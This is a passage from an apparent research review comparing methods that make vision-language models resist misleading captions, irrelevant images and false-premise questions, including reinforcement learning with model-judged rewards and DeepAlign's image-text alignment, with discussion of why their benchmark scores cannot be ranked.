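VLMClassifier fine-tunes a model to classify photographs from ImageNet. One version uses only those photographs, and another also uses LLaVA-Instruct. In tests by Cai and colleagues, both versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B scored about 36% on MMBench and on SEED-Bench, a similar test, compared with 64.3% and 63.4% for the original model.

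The paper compares these scores with 73.7% and 68.4% for its own method, but those figures are for the 13-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.1% and 64.6%, which is still far better than VLMClassifier.

Answer format may explain part of the damage. The classification-tuned models scored only about 15% on Mini-ImageNet with nothing added, although its photographs come from ImageNet and guessing among four options would give 25%. The models may have been writing the names of objects, as they had learned to do, when the test expected the letter of an option. If so, the low scores on general visual questions could also understate their visual ability.

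Classification tuning nearly removed the effect of irrelevant images on OpenBookQA. The most harmful image lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points, compared with 6.0 before tuning. The paper doesn't discuss this result.

### Rewarding a model for noticing a contradiction

Sometimes the question itself conflicts with the image. For example, a user might ask what colour the ball is in a photograph of a dog surfing, when there is no ball. The model should point out that there is no ball, because if it only ignores the misleading text, it has no clear question left to answer.

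Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, made 20,000 questions that contradict their images. They took the images and original questions from an existing collection and had GPT-4o-mini change an object, attribute or relationship in each question. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the correct answers from text descriptions of the conflicts, and people checked the results. The researchers kept 2,000 questions for testing.

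They compared three remedies:

- A prompt told the model to check whether the image contained what the question mentioned.
- Supervised tuning trained the model to reproduce the correct answers to 10,000 questions.
- Reinforcement learning let the model write its own answers to 1,000 questions. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave a reward of +1 if an answer meant the same as the correct one and −1 if it didn't. Training made rewarded answers more likely.

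The table shows how often each model accepted the false premise, in percent, as judged by GPT-4o. The last two columns are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Before | Prompt | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
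| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |

Reinforcement learning had the lowest rate for every model. Llama's ratings also put reinforcement learning first, but GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence because Llama had supplied the rewards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works better because the model explores many ways of answering, while supervised tuning teaches it to copy one.

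The improvement for InstructBLIP is misleading because the model began to produce long, repetitive and irrelevant answers during training. Such answers may never mention the missing ball, so they can lower the rate without being useful. GPT-4o's average score for the model's answers fell from 1.85 to 1.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. The rate also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

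Reinforcement learning was generally less stable, and the group limited it to 1,000 questions because longer training made models collapse. After reinforcement learning, InstructBLIP's scores on two other benchmarks fell by about three quarters, while Qwen2-VL-7B hardly changed on most tasks.

Every question in the test contains a contradiction, so a model that always replied that the object was missing would get a perfect score. Qwen's stable scores on other benchmarks make it unlikely that Qwen does this, but the test should also include matched questions whose premises are true.

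### Training on both true and false captions

Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a problem closer to false captions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions, plus 2,100 geometry problems. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0.1 for the format alone.

Each time a spatial or counting question came up in training, it had a 10% chance of appearing with a wrong caption and a 10% chance of appearing with a correct one. Another 20% of the time, the program began the model's reasoning with a statement that was correct or incorrect equally often. The question was unchanged the other 60% of the time.

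Training only on false captions risks teaching the model to reject every caption, so the training data also includes true ones. With equal numbers of each, the model gains nothing by always accepting or always rejecting captions and has to use the image.

After this training, models were almost as accurate with a misleading caption as without one, whereas models trained without the added material lost much more accuracy. The training helped less when the program started the model's reasoning with a false statement. It also didn't stop the written reasoning from increasingly disagreeing with the final answer. Rewarding agreement between the two fixed this, but combining the reward with the added captions made training unstable.

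*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning with altered images, to fine-tune models that choose a robot's actions from camera images and a written instruction. One altered view removes distracting objects and changes the background's colours and textures, and the model should choose nearly the same actions as it did for the original. Another changes the target object, for example by turning it, and the model should respond differently.

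The second objective would be a useful addition to the consistency loss, which only ever rewards sameness.

### Aligning images and text inside the model

*DeepAlign* (Li, Miao and colleagues, CVPR 2026) uses "modality conflict" in a different sense, to mean that a model integrates images and text poorly even when the two agree. The method adds small trainable layers, totalling 200 million weights, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

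The first part of the training moves the model's internal representation of an image closer to its representation of text. A classifier learns to distinguish the two, and its gradients show which features differ most. The new layers learn to shift the image's representation in the direction given by the difference between the image's and the caption's features.

The second part preserves visual detail. It compares every pair of patches in an image and trains the model to find them as similar or as different as DINOv2 does:

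L_visual = (μ / n²) × Σ (Sim(h_i, h_j) − Sim(g_i, g_j))²

Here h_i is the multimodal model's representation of patch i, g_i is DINOv2's, n is the number of patches and μ is a weight.

DeepAlign raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMBench from 62.1 to 68.2, but newer models gained less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 82.2 to 83.2, and InternVL3-8B from 82.1 to 83.6. LLaVA's score fell to 63.5 without the first part of the method and to 65.4 without the second.

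The test closest to modality interference used three language tasks, such as translation, that come with a related picture. Before the training, LLaVA did worse with the picture than without it, and afterwards it did better. Li and colleagues did not add false captions or unrelated photographs, however. I-MoF, which also drew on DINOv2, improved ordinary benchmark scores without making LLaVA resistant to misleading text. DeepAlign's gains on standard benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that it would resist such text.

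### Why the scores can't be ranked

These methods target different behaviours. Cai and colleagues count how often a model picks the right option despite irrelevant material. Zhang's group counts how often a model accepts a false premise in an open-ended answer, and DeepAlign's main results come from benchmarks with no added conflict. The 54-point drop in LLaVA's rate of accepting false premises and the 55-point rise in its accuracy under false captions are similar in size, but they measure different behaviours, so neither predicts the other.

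Even scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 86.6 on MMBench in the paper by Cai and colleagues and 82.2 in *DeepAlign*. On ScienceQA, it scores 85.1 in the first paper and 89.0 in the second. These gaps are larger than any gain either method achieves for Qwen on those benchmarks, and they probably come from differences in prompts, scoring or the choice of questions.

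The training data also differ, with Cai's group using thousands of multiple-choice questions and DeepAlign using images with captions. A fair comparison would start from the same model, give each method the same data and computing time, and test all of them on false captions, true captions and questions with false premises. Zhang and colleagues have released their code and questions, so testing the PGD-trained models on false premises would be an easy first step.
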